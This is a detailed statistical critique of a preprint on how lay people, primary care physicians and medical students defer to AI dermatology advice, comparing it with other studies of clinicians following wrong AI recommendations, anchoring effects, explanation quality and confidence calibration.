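Xu and colleagues also used what they call a linear mixed model to compare how often PCPs and medical students received the deferential label. PCPs were 6.7 percentage points less likely to receive it than otherwise similar students (interval 0.4 to 13.0, p = 0.037).

A random intercept for participants cannot work in this model because each person has only one label. In the equation for participant i, the intercept u(i) and the error e(i) appear only as a sum. If a PCP is deferential when the model predicts that she probably won't be, she may have a stable tendency to follow the AI, or she may have been unlucky with her images. A second label from a new set of images would help to separate these explanations. With one label, we can estimate only the total variance of the two terms, and any split between them fits equally well.

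Unless the model includes another grouping, such as the network through which each participant was recruited, it reduces to an ordinary linear regression. The 6.7-point estimate may still be valid, but the label "mixed" does not mean that the researchers adjusted for individual tendencies.

Because the model is linear, it can also predict probabilities above 100%. Its intercept is 0.515, and it adds 0.329 for Asian participants and 0.576 for participants under 18. An Asian medical student under 18 therefore has a 142% predicted chance of being deferential when the other characteristics are at their reference values and the questionnaire scores are zero. An ordinary logistic regression would keep predictions below 100%.

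A better approach is to model each answer on AI-wrong cases instead of the label. Each participant then contributes at least two outcomes, the minimum needed to estimate a participant intercept, u(i), and the model can also include an image intercept. A large estimated variance of u(i) would show that some people follow wrong advice much more consistently than others.

### Many tests and few physicians

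The lay model tests three interactions between a form of explanation and the AI being wrong, and only the one for text is significant (p = 0.032). At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, one test in 20 will produce a false positive when there is no real effect, so running three tests raises the chance of getting at least one. The Bonferroni correction, a strict remedy, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which raises 0.032 to 0.096, above the threshold. The correction would be unnecessary if the researchers had singled out text before they saw the data. If they emphasised text because it stood out, the corrected value is more appropriate.

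The preprint's analysis of explanation quality has the same problem with multiple comparisons. Three dermatologists rated the explanations, and the researchers compared text with heat maps and with similar images, at high and low quality, for right and wrong predictions. If these eight comparisons were independent and no real differences existed, there would be a 34% chance of at least one false positive. In the supplementary results, three have p-values below 0.05, the smallest being 0.020, and none remains significant after the correction. The main text gives p = 0.002 for the comparison with the smallest p-value, which would remain significant. The claim that lay people trusted poor written explanations more than poor heat maps therefore depends on which value is correct.

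Another common mistake is to compare p-values instead of effects. Lay people were 3.3 points more accurate on light skin than on dark skin before they saw the AI's advice (p = 0.007), and 1.7 points more accurate afterwards (p = 0.166). Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that AI can reduce the disparity. But a significant gap followed by a non-significant one does not show that the gap shrank. That requires a test of the interaction between skin tone and round, and its p-value is 0.356. (The interaction's printed value, +0.6 points, would even mean a slightly wider gap.)

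The PCP models also estimate many coefficients from few people. The main model has 31 coefficients, and if the two arms were split evenly, only about 76 PCPs would have answered before seeing the AI's advice. Some of the coefficients must rest on a handful of people. One is for PCPs under 18, an implausible age for a practising doctor. The categories for years of experience also overlap, with separate groups for "1-3" and "0-5" years.

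With so few people, a non-significant result may mean only that the experiment could not detect the effect. For PCPs on AI-wrong images, the difference between text and the basic form was +2.8 points, with an interval from −9.3 to 14.9. The data are therefore compatible with text making the doctors' accuracy anywhere from 9 points worse to 15 points better than the basic form did. An 80% chance of detecting a difference requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, which is 17 points here. The lay experiment could detect about 11 points in the equivalent comparison.

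By the same calculation, the lay experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if the true value was about 15 points. If the true value is the 11.3 points the researchers found, an identical experiment would have only a 57% chance of reaching significance again. Experiments with this little power tend to overestimate the effects they detect, because smaller estimates do not reach significance.

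## Do clinicians resist wrong advice better than lay people?

Rules on medical AI rely on doctors to catch its mistakes, so they protect patients only if doctors can recognise wrong advice. A 2024 policy of the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license American doctors, holds physicians responsible for their use of AI and accountable for any harm that results (quoted in Ashoo, 2026, *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*). Under the European Union's AI Act, people are also expected to oversee AI systems in healthcare and to accept or reject their recommendations (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026, *Doctors vs. Algorithms*).

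Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors can do this better than the public. Their argument runs like this:

1. When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 15 to 21 percentage points, but the PCPs' accuracy barely changed.
2. The PCPs therefore resisted the wrong advice.
3. Their medical expertise enabled them to resist it.

The results suggest only that primary care physicians (PCPs) who had already recognised a disease kept their diagnosis when the AI contradicted it. Most PCPs had not recognised the disease, and the accuracy figures can't show how those doctors responded to wrong advice. In other experiments, trained physicians often followed wrong advice.

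### How the advice changed the PCPs' accuracy

The AI's advice raised the PCPs' top-1 accuracy from 11.5% to 33.0% and their top-3 accuracy from 16.1% to 59.6%. The top-1 gain was 20 to 25 points for each of the four main diseases.

The table compares the overall gains, in percentage points, with those of the lay people:

| Form of advice | Lay people | PCPs, top-1 | PCPs, top-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
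| Basic (prediction and confidence only) | +4.8 | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Language-model text | +7.7 | +17.7 | +36.9 |

The four forms rank in opposite orders for PCPs and lay people on top-1 accuracy, but the differences between forms among PCPs are small compared with the noise. Text raised PCPs' accuracy by 8.1 points less than the basic form did, with an interval from 20.7 points less to 4.4 points more.

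On images the AI got wrong, the PCPs' top-1 accuracy changed by 0 to +2.1 points across the four forms, with p-values from 0.328 to 1. The largest change probably comes from a single answer. If 24 PCPs each saw two of these images, and one PCP gained one right answer while the others' scores stayed the same, a paired t-test would give a change of 2.1 points and a p-value of 0.328. The preprint's abstract describes PCPs as "benefiting irrespective of AI accuracy", but one answer is far too little evidence for that claim.

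### Doctors who already knew the diagnosis

The PCPs started with low accuracy, so they had only a few right answers to lose. The group averages imply that about 17% of PCPs finished with at least one right answer on an image the AI got wrong. There were 96 PCPs, 24 for each form of advice, so this is about 16 doctors, with at least that many right answers. Accuracy on these images hardly changed, so the PCPs must have started with about the same number of right answers.

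Lay people gave up an estimated 21% to 30% of the right answers that the AI contradicted. At that rate, the PCPs would have lost three to five of their 16 right answers. They had no net loss, and even at the lower rate, losing none would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. This suggests that PCPs held on to their right answers better than lay people did, but the evidence is rough because other PCPs who found the right diagnosis on a second look could have offset a few losses.

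The difference may have more to do with the task than with the doctors. A lay person who guesses between melanoma and mole will be right half the time. Lay people scored 69.7%, which is what they would score if they recognised about 39% of the images and guessed the rest. About 30 of those 70 points would then come from lucky guesses. With text, their accuracy on images the AI got wrong fell by 21 points. They could have lost all 21 points by abandoning lucky guesses, without giving up any answer they knew.

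A primary care physician (PCP) who typed the right diagnosis had almost certainly recognised the disease, since she could hardly have guessed it from a list of 445. The difference between PCPs and lay people might therefore show only that people of any background keep an answer they are sure of. Researchers could test this by comparing the two groups on answers given with the same confidence, since both groups rated their confidence every time.

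### Doctors who did not know the diagnosis

Nearly nine in ten of the PCPs' first diagnoses were wrong, and accuracy doesn't register a switch from one wrong diagnosis to another.

The images that the AI diagnosed correctly give some idea of how readily the PCPs took its advice. If their accuracy did not change on the images the AI got wrong, their overall gain of 21.5 points must have come from a gain of about 27 points on the images it got right. That would mean the PCPs moved the AI's correct diagnosis into first place in about 31% of the cases where their own first entry was wrong. The equivalent estimates for lay people range from 28% with the basic form to 44% with text, so the PCPs were about as willing as lay people to adopt the AI's answer.

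PCPs were much more willing to put the right diagnosis somewhere on their list. By the same calculation for top-3 accuracy, they added it in about 65% of the cases where their list had lacked it. A doctor loses little by adding a possibility in second or third place, and in a real clinic that may be a sensible way to handle a suggestion she can't confirm.

A doctor who doesn't recognise a rash may also find it hard to judge whether the AI has recognised it. If the PCPs treated wrong suggestions exactly as they treated right ones, they would have put a wrong AI diagnosis first on about 3 in 10 AI-wrong images and listed it on about two-thirds of them. The accuracy results would look nearly the same as they do now. Anyone with the PCPs' typed answers could find out whether they did this by counting how often they added the AI's wrong diagnosis to their lists. Xu and colleagues have said they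 will share their data for scientific use.

It is also difficult to call the PCPs good judges of advice, because they did not rank most of the AI's correct diagnoses first. A doctor who is slow to accept any advice will reject some wrong advice too.

Xu and colleagues describe medical expertise as a "cognitive firewall". They say lay people use the AI's explanation to form a belief, while PCPs use it to check a hypothesis they already hold. That could well describe the PCPs who knew the diagnosis. But most of the PCPs' hypotheses were wrong, and checking the AI's explanation against a wrong hypothesis offers little protection against wrong advice and could even lead a doctor to reject right advice.

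### Text explanations and confidence

Language-model text produced the highest deferential proportion among lay people and the lowest among PCPs. Xu and colleagues take this as further evidence that experts resist persuasive but wrong explanations. However, text did not differ significantly from any other form among lay people (p = 0.169 to 0.433) or PCPs (p = 0.268 to 0.587).

The two groups also read different kinds of explanations. For PCPs, the researchers prompted GPT-4V to address a medical expert with basic knowledge of dermatology, gave it no checklist like the ABCDE rule, and told it that the image showed an inflammatory disease. That description doesn't fit cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer. PCPs may have found some explanations unconvincing because they were worse, or because the model had no familiar checklist to organise them around.

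The evidence on confidence is more favourable to the PCPs. Before they saw any advice, their confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.084), but with text advice the correlation rose to 0.494 (p = 0.010). When the AI was wrong, text advice weakened the match between confidence and accuracy among lay people but not among PCPs, for whom the other forms of advice weakened it.

The correlation of 0.494 between PCPs' confidence and accuracy is weak evidence that they are more confident when they are right, which would let them follow the AI on a doubtful case and still know that they need a second opinion. The p-value implies that the correlation comes from only about 26 PCPs, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. With so few data points, each must represent a doctor rather than an answer. The correlation therefore shows that the more accurate doctors were more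 confident overall, but not that any one doctor was more confident in her right answers than in her wrong ones. The evidence is even weaker for images the AI got wrong, because only four or five of the 26 doctors would have had any right answers.

Xu and colleagues also asked the PCPs whether they would send the patient to a dermatologist, order a biopsy, do both or do neither. These decisions may matter more to a patient than the order of three diagnoses. If the AI mislabels a lymphoma as a harmless rash, a doctor who accepts the label but orders a biopsy will probably still find the cancer. Top-1 accuracy scores that doctor the same as one who rejects the label, diagnoses a different harmless rash and misses the cancer by sending the patient home.

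### PCPs and medical students on the same task

Medical students and PCPs did the same task, so a difference in tasks cannot explain the gap between them. Students were 6.7 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar PCPs to be labeled deferential. In the same model, participants who knew more about skin disease were 7.3 points less likely to be labeled deferential than those who knew less (interval 2.2 to 12.4, p = 0.005).

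Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise makes people use AI more carefully. But more skilled people are labelled deferential less often even when everyone ignores the AI.

A gap of less than 4 points in unaided accuracy is enough to produce the whole 6.7-point difference. If everyone ignored the AI and saw two images with wrong AI advice, about 78% of PCPs would receive the label, as would 85% of students if their unaided accuracy were 7.8%.

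The result for skin knowledge has the same weakness. In the main model of top-1 accuracy, PCPs with more knowledge scored 4.3 points higher than those with less, averaged over both rounds, though the interval is wide, from 3.3 points lower to 12 points higher. If the true gap is 4.3 points and everyone ignored the AI, the more knowledgeable PCPs would receive the deferential label about 7 or 8 points less often, which matches the association Xu and colleagues found.

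More years of practice had no clear benefit either. Compared with PCPs who had practised for 1 to 3 years, those with 5 to 10 years scored 3.7 points higher, those with 10 to 20 years scored 4.9 points higher, and those with less than a year scored 6.3 points higher. All of these differences could be due to chance. Seniority may matter little for this task, since a general doctor can practise for a long time without seeing many cases of cutaneous T-cell lymphoma.

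The PCPs saw only photographs, so they also lacked much of what an experienced doctor would normally use to question a diagnosis. They didn't know the patient's age or medical history, and they couldn't ask how long the rash had been there or whether the patient had been bitten by a tick, which would help to identify Lyme disease. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that diagnosing from an image alone departs significantly from clinical practice. With the missing information, PCPs might reject wrong advice more often than they did in the experiment, and their advantage over students might grow.

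It would be fairer to compare how often primary care physicians and students added the AI's wrong diagnosis to a list that didn't already include it, because this doesn't require the two groups to be equally accurate without the AI.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,855 diagnostic decisions from 257 medical students, 15 from each, and found that explanations improved decisions when the algorithm was right and made them worse when it was wrong. Text had both effects on lay people in the dermatology experiment. So at least the early years of medical training don't make people immune to a persuasive explanation of a wrong diagnosis.

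### Specialists and other doctors

Researchers disagreed about the value of expertise well before the dermatology experiment. Xu and colleagues themselves cite a 2020 study of skin cancer diagnosis by Tschandl and colleagues in two ways. In their introduction, it is an example of research in which medical experience made minimal difference. In their discussion, it supports the claim that experts are better than non-experts at adopting AI. (Tschandl is also one of the co-authors of the dermatology experiment.)

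In a 2021 experiment, Gaube and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving radiologists and other physicians the same chest X-rays and the same advice. Radiologists were more accurate than the other physicians with both accurate and inaccurate advice, but both groups scored around 40 points lower when the advice was inaccurate.

Another measure is the share of right answers lost when the advice was inaccurate. The radiologists did slightly better on this measure, losing 44% against 50% for the others, but they still lost nearly half of their right answers in their own specialty. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their finding contrasts with this earlier work, which they note came from outside dermatology.

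In the ear study by Yi and colleagues, professors were right far more often than junior residents when they rejected the AI's diagnosis. But the AI was also wrong more often when it disagreed with professors, so both groups did roughly twice as well as they would have by rejecting its answers at random. The professors' better record therefore doesn't by itself show that they were better at spotting the AI's errors. The study can't rule out a real difference in judgement, however, because the professors made only 26 rejections and the junior residents 48.

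### Doctors with more right answers to lose

If the PCPs' low starting point hid the effect of wrong advice, the effect should be easier to see among doctors who usually make the right decision. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint on such a group. The researchers gave 225 physicians written cases from neurocritical care (intensive care for serious brain conditions), together with AI advice. In the decisions the researchers targeted, the physicians made a harmful choice 2.0% of the time when the advice was sound and 49.4% of the time when the researchers had deliberately steered it towards harm. Only 2 of the 225 physicians detected the manipulation.

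The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its design probably exaggerates the danger from ordinary mistakes. The researchers chose which decisions to attack and could make the advice as misleading as they liked, whereas a classifier's errors aren't selected to be persuasive. The 2.0% figure was also measured with good advice. The physicians might have made more harmful choices with no advice, so part of the 47-point difference may be the benefit of good advice rather than the damage from bad advice.

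Comparing accuracy with right and wrong advice puts the dermatology results in the same form. The figures for lay people and PCPs are based on the assumption that the images the AI got right and those it got wrong were equally difficult to diagnose without its advice.

| Participants and task | With right advice | With wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people, melanoma or mole | about 80% | about 53% | about 28 points |
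| PCPs, free-text diagnosis (top-1) | about 39% | about 12% | about 27 points |
| Radiologists, chest X-rays | 90.5% | 50.4% | 40 points |
| Other physicians, chest X-rays | 75.3% | 37.8% | 38 points |
| Physicians, neurocritical care (choices that were not harmful) | 98.0% | 50.6% | 47 points |

The tasks are too different for the table to rank the groups. The gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice was similar for lay people (28 points) and PCPs (27 points), but about 17 of the lay people's points were losses from wrong advice, while nearly all of the PCPs' were gains from right advice. This could mean that the PCPs were excellent at telling right advice from wrong, or that they took advice indiscriminately but were almost never right without it, so wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy. The other physicians in the table were often right without advice, and they did much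 worse with wrong advice than with right advice.

### Physicians who could have learned that the AI was wrong

Participants in all of these experiments had to judge the advice from the case itself. Doctors in practice also see what happens to their patients, which might eventually teach them that a system is unreliable. Vinas and colleagues tested whether physicians learn this way, but for treatment rather than diagnosis.

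The physicians in both experiments were recruited through Prolific. After attention checks, 105 remained in the first experiment, with an average of 13 years of professional experience, and 118 in the second, with an average of 11. Each physician treated 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

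The labels were unrelated to the drug's effect. The drug worked equally well in both groups in Experiment 1 and had no effect in either group in Experiment 2. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1, "high" | Experiment 1, "low" | Experiment 2, "high" | Experiment 2, "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
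| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who received the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Average rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The physicians gave the drug far more often to patients with the "high" label and rated it more effective for those patients. This harmed the "low" group in Experiment 1, where the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points. Treating that group less often led to about 5 fewer recoveries among its 30 patients.

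Following a label can also hide the evidence against it. In Experiment 1, the average physician left only about 3 of the 30 "high" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients would do without the drug. Vinas and colleagues suggest that several biases may work together. In their account, people start by trusting the classification, give the drug mainly where they expect it to work, and credit the drug when many treated patients recover.

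The physicians' errors were partly reasonable. The instructions didn't say whether anyone had tested the AI system, so the physicians had no particular reason to doubt it. Their own evidence about the labels was also noisy. In Experiment 1, each physician treated about 27 "high" patients and 17 "low" ones, so the two recovery rates would often differ by 10 or 15 percentage points by chance. A physician who began with reasonable trust in the label might see nothing that clearly contradicted it.

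Some physicians may also have misunderstood the question and reported how many treated patients got better instead of how much difference the drug made. The average rating for "high" patients was close to 70 in both experiments, and 70% of treated patients recovered. Such a misunderstanding could explain why physicians rated a useless drug so highly in Experiment 2. It can't explain why they rated the drug about 20 points lower for the "low" group, because treated patients in that group recovered just as often.

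The results support the article's subtitle, "Physicians, too, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions". But the experiments included only physicians, so they don't show that physicians and lay people are equally susceptible. For that comparison, Vinas and colleagues rely on their own earlier work with anonymous internet users. In *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2025), people generally trusted an incorrect classification and partly neglected what they saw during the task. Those experiments also examined the effect of scarce treatment, and they did not explicitly present the classification as the work of an AI. Comparing such different studies could easily miss a difference in susceptibility between physicians and the public.

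The task also gave the physicians little chance to use their expertise. The disease was invented, so they knew nothing about it, and the label was their only information about each patient. The experiments tested whether physicians are better than other people at learning from outcomes, which is only one part of expertise. A physician who knew the disease could have compared the label with the patient's symptoms and history.

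Medical training might encourage physicians to follow a system like this. Vinas and colleagues point out that most physicians learn to work within established classifications and protocols, and to challenge them only with a strong reason. This is usually good practice, because the people who develop a protocol have seen far more patients than any single doctor, but it becomes a weakness when a classification looks official and is wrong. Vinas and colleagues suggest that physicians with more training in clinical research might be quicker to test the labels against their patients' results, but they did not examine this.

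### Stated attitudes and actual decisions

Physicians' opinions of AI did not significantly predict who would follow the labels. In Experiment 1, Vinas and colleagues asked the physicians how reliable the classification had been, and the average rating was 3.65 out of 5. Physicians who gave higher ratings did not treat the two groups of patients significantly more differently (p = 0.843), although the researchers had expected them to. General attitudes towards AI did not significantly predict the difference in treatment either (p = 0.073 for positive attitudes and p = 0.146 for negative ones). With 105 physicians, the experiment could have missed a weak relationship.

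Vinas and colleagues suggest that people's automatic attitudes towards technology may differ from the ones they report. A simpler possible explanation is that physicians use a label, whatever they think of its source, because it is the only information they have. In either case, a hospital could not rely on a questionnaire like this one to find the doctors most likely to follow a faulty system.

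## When users accept advice and when they override it

Physicians' opinions of AI poorly predicted who would follow its advice, so the circumstances may matter more: when the advice appears, how it is explained, the user's confidence and characteristics, and the features of the case. Xu and colleagues collected some evidence on all of these, but they randomized only the order and form of the advice. Their other results are associations and may have other causes.

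### Seeing the advice first

Lay people were deferential more often if they saw the AI's advice before answering. Averaged over the four forms of advice, the deferential proportion was 8.4 percentage points higher in the AI-first arm than in the human-first arm. After adjustment for age, gender and other characteristics, the difference was not significant for any single form:

| Form of advice | Lay people, AI-first minus human-first | PCPs, AI-first minus human-first |
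|---|---|---|
| Basic | +9.7 points (p = 0.096) | −0.2 points (p = 0.978) |
| Heat map | +9.9 (p = 0.084) | +9.9 (p = 0.198) |
| Similar images | +9.8 (p = 0.067) | +9.0 (p = 0.412) |
| Language-model text | +7.4 (p = 0.170) | +12.1 (p = 0.150) |

The evidence from lay people is stronger than it looks from these p-values, because all four differences have the same sign and a similar size, and each test uses only about a quarter of the participants. With roughly 311 people in each arm, the unadjusted difference of 8.4 points has a standard error of about 4, which gives an interval from about 0.5 to 16. Order probably did affect lay people, though perhaps only slightly.

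The evidence for the PCPs is much weaker. Among those who saw text, the unadjusted deferential proportion was 19.0 points higher in the AI-first arm, a difference of only three or four doctors in groups this small. Adjustment reduces the difference to 12.1 points, with an interval from −4.4 to 28.6.

Xu told Columbia DBMI that text shown first produced "particularly strong deference" among physicians, but in the preprint's AI-first arm, PCPs with text were not more deferential than those with the other forms. In the adjusted model, their deference was 1 to 7 points lower, and none of these gaps was significant. Text does have the largest difference between the AI-first and human-first arms, but only because so few PCPs with text were deferential in the human-first arm, and that low figure could be chance.

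Whether participants saw the AI's advice in the first round or only in the second had little effect on final accuracy. In the first round, the AI-first arm was more accurate by 5.4 points among lay people and 22.6 points among PCPs, because only that arm had seen the advice. In the second round, the difference in accuracy (human-first minus AI-first) was 0.5 points among lay people (interval −1.7 to 2.6) and −2.0 points among PCPs (interval −9.1 to 5.0).

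Deference can rise while overall accuracy stays the same. If all lay people were equally likely to err on each image where the AI was wrong, a rise in the deferential proportion from 42% to 50% would mean about 6 more errors per 100 such images. The AI was wrong on only 2 of the 12 images, so overall accuracy would fall by about 1 percentage point. Accepting correct advice slightly more often on the other ten would offset that loss.

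### Anchoring and the missing baseline

Xu and colleagues attribute the extra deference to anchoring, the tendency of the first piece of information to pull later judgements towards it. Someone who reads the AI's diagnosis of melanoma before studying a mole may look for an irregular border and see one in a slightly uneven edge. If they had studied the mole first and judged its edge smooth, they would have to reverse that judgement to agree with the AI.

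Commitment could produce the same difference. People who have typed an answer may defend it because it is theirs. If so, participants in the human-first arm would be accepting too little advice, and those in the AI-first arm may not be anchored at all. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding a group that studies the image for the same length of time, writes nothing down, and then sees the advice.

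Accuracy barely changed when the AI-first participants answered again after the advice disappeared from the screen (+0.2 points for lay people and +2.3 for PCPs). The AI's influence evidently lasted, but participants may have remembered its answer and still thought it was good evidence, so this result doesn't settle the question either.

Nobody in the AI-first arm answered without advice, so researchers can't calculate a switch rate or an accuracy change for anyone in it. They can still compare the two arms' averages, because random assignment makes the human-first arm's unaided accuracy of 69.7% a fair estimate of what the AI-first arm would have scored without advice.

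### A trial of AI as first or second opinion

In a trial with physicians, seeing the AI's analysis first did no clear harm and may have helped. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on diagnosis. In one arm, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 answered with conventional resources, then submitted their answers to the AI and could revise them. In both arms, the AI also compared the two analyses and criticised each proposed diagnosis.

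Two physicians graded every answer without knowing how the participant had produced it:

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders was not significant (3.0 points, interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI first did score 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16).

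With an AI this accurate, moving towards its answer usually improves a person's score, whether they anchored on that answer or weighed the evidence carefully. The comparison doesn't separate out the cases the AI got wrong, where anchoring would do harm. Like the dermatology experiment, the trial also has no unaided answers from the people who saw the AI's answer first.

The AI seemed to anchor on the physicians' diagnoses too. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each arm. The AI's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 1 case when the AI went first and in 14 when the physician went first. A chatbot that has read the doctor's answer is therefore not a fully independent second opinion and may repeat the doctor's mistake. Software could avoid this by generating the AI's analysis before giving the AI the doctor's answer, even if the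 doctor sees the analysis only after answering.

In *Who Goes First?* by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists agreed with the AI less often if they had to give a provisional answer first, whether or not the AI was right. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Answering first may therefore protect people from wrong advice partly by making them more resistant to all advice.

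### Written explanations and their quality

In the human-first arm, lay people given text were 4.0 to 7.4 points more likely to be deferential than those given other forms of advice. After adjustment, PCPs given text were 8.2 points less likely to be deferential than those given the basic form and 5.3 points more likely than those given heat maps. None of these differences was significant.

The preprint probably overstates the precision of these comparisons. With about 78 lay people in each group and one yes-or-no label per person, the difference between text and the basic form should have a standard error of about 8 points. The published interval implies a standard error of 5.2 points, which would require roughly twice as many people. The model may have counted each participant twice, once for each round. If so, this interval should be about 40% wider, and the intervals in the similar models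 of deference probably should be too.

The researchers also asked whether the quality of an explanation mattered. Three dermatologists scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for correctness (how well it fitted the image) and informativeness (how far it supported a diagnosis). An explanation counted as high quality if it averaged at least 3 on both. Agreement among the dermatologists was only fair or moderate, so some explanations near the threshold could easily have been classified differently.

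The table compares how much text changed lay people's accuracy with how much the two visual explanations did, in percentage points:

| AI's diagnosis and quality of explanation | Text minus heat maps | Text minus similar images |
|---|---|---|
| Right, high | −0.6 | +3.6 |
| Right, low | +11.3 | +9.3 |
| Wrong, high | −12.0 | −5.1 |
| Wrong, low | −4.6 | +1.0 |

When the AI was right, text had a clear advantage only if the explanations were poor. Xu and colleagues interpret this as misplaced trust, meaning that lay people believed the text without being able to judge it. (None of the p-values in the supplementary results remains significant after correction for eight comparisons.)

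The same model implies that right advice improved accuracy by about 10 points more with poor text than with good text. Differences between the images are a more likely reason than a preference for bad explanations. A subtle melanoma has few visible features for the language model to describe, so the text is poor. Many lay people also miss it at first, so they have an error to correct. The poor texts and the poor heat maps could also belong to different images. A cleaner experiment would show some people a good explanation of an image and others a bad explanation of the same image.

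When the AI was wrong, good and poor texts lowered accuracy by almost the same amount in the model, with a difference of about a point at most. One of the preprint's examples shows how a good explanation can mislead. The classifier labelled a dysplastic nevus, an irregular but benign mole, as a melanoma. GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match. This is a warning sign for melanoma, but some unusual moles have it too. Xu and colleagues say that the texts rarely contained invented signs but often cited criteria that were only partly present or hard to see. Removing fabrications would therefore leave much of the problem in place.

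Xu and colleagues suggest that text explanations persuade lay people because they are easy to follow. People have to interpret a heat map or carefully compare similar images, while text gives them a finished argument. Text may also change what people see, since someone who reads about an irregular border may then perceive one. This is plausible, but the experiment measured only the effect of the whole explanation, so it can't show whether the text's fluency, the features it named or its confident tone persuaded people.

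### How confidence tracked accuracy

Lay people's confidence rose by 1.9 percentage points after they saw the advice, whether it came as text or in the basic form. But on images the AI got wrong, text weakened the match between confidence and accuracy (p < 0.001), so people's own doubts gave them little warning of a mistake.

Among PCPs, confidence rose significantly with text (3.5 points, interval 1.2 to 5.8, calculated from the estimate and p-value) and with heat maps (2.8 points, interval 0.5 to 5.1). Text raised their confidence most but their top-1 accuracy least, although the differences between forms were not significant. Text also improved the match between their confidence and accuracy, but only about 26 doctors contributed to that result.

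In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), explanations similarly increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses, and also their trust in the system, compared with AI advice alone. An increase in confidence is useful only if it is larger for correct diagnoses than for wrong ones.

Users can rely on how sure they are to decide whether to override the AI or accept its advice only if their confidence predicts their accuracy. Before the PCPs saw any advice, the correlation between their confidence and accuracy was only 0.084, so the more confident doctors had little more reason than the others to override the AI.

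Experience or knowledge of a disease can also raise confidence with little or no gain in accuracy. Lay people who had experience of skin disease were 6.7 points more confident than those who had none (p < 0.001), but their accuracy was almost identical (0.2 points lower). PCPs who knew more about skin disease were 13.7 points more confident than those who knew less, but only an estimated 4.3 points more accurate.

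The dermatology experiment recorded confidence before and after the advice, so researchers could compare how often the same person switched after a confident first answer and after a doubtful one. This would test more directly whether people keep the answers they are sure of and give up the ones they doubt.

### Personal traits

The table gives the main associations with being deferential, in percentage points. The intervals are those in the preprint and may be too narrow.

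| Characteristic | Participants | Change in the chance of being deferential |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra point of trust in AI | Lay people, human-first | +2.8 (1.9 to 3.7) |
| | Lay people, both orders | +2.0 (1.4 to 2.7) |
| | PCPs, human-first | +0.5 (−0.8 to 1.8) |
| Each extra point on the reasoning test | PCPs, human-first | −6.8 (−11.3 to −2.2) |
| | PCPs, both orders | −3.9 (−7.7 to 0.0) |
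| | PCPs and medical students | −4.4 (−6.6 to −2.2) |
| Experience of skin disease | Lay people, human-first | +13.5 (5.5 to 21.5) |
| | Lay people, both orders | +4.7 (−1.1 to 10.5) |

People with higher reasoning scores deferred less in all three samples, although the samples overlap. Diagnostic skill seems to explain only part of this association. Each additional point on the reasoning test was associated with top-1 accuracy only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points higher, depending on the model. Even if everyone ignored the AI, that difference in accuracy would lower the chance of being labelled deferential by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

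Among lay people, the association between trusting the AI and agreeing with it would hold even if the intervals were much wider, though agreeing with the AI may have raised their trust rather than the other way around. The AI was usually right in this experiment, so trusting it did not hurt lay people's accuracy, which was about 0.5 points higher for each extra point of trust.

The result for skin-disease experience is less reliable. If the association is 13.5 points in the human-first arm and 4.7 points across both arms, it must be close to zero or slightly negative in the AI-first arm. Experience might matter only when people answer first, but chance would explain the difference between the arms at least as well.

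Among PCPs and medical students, higher scores on the open-mindedness questionnaire went with slightly more deference (0.7 points per questionnaire point, p = 0.006). Agreeing with any of the six statements indicates a closed mind (one is that loyalty to your beliefs matters even against the evidence), so higher scores mean more open-mindedness only if the researchers reversed them. The researchers don't report in the preprint whether they did. If they did, the result might arise because people willing to change their minds accept both good and bad advice more readily.

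Differences between age groups are easy to overinterpret when the groups are small. Lay people aged 55 to 64 were 59.6 points more likely to be deferential than those aged 18 to 24, but those aged 45 to 54 were 13.9 points less likely. A real effect of ageing is unlikely to reverse so sharply, and the wide interval for the 55 to 64 group (35 to 84 points) suggests that it contained few people.

In the experiment by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, medical students who were more confident, more able or more senior followed the algorithm's advice less. These traits overlap, since senior students are usually more able and more confident. Able students, like the professors in the ear study, have better reason to keep their own answer. But following advice less is a sign of good judgement only if the advice they reject is wrong more often than the advice they accept.

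### Subtle and atypical cases

Xu and colleagues also looked at images that the AI got right but most people got wrong, and images that the AI got wrong but most people got right. The AI tended to do better when the signs of disease were subtle, and people tended to do better when the image showed atypical symptoms or unexpected features.

This makes sense because a classifier can detect faint patterns learned from thousands of images, but an unusual presentation may resemble nothing in its training data. A person can notice that something is odd and give it less weight. If the pattern holds generally, users should be more willing to accept the AI's answer when they see little evidence either way in the image, and to override it when they can point to something unusual.

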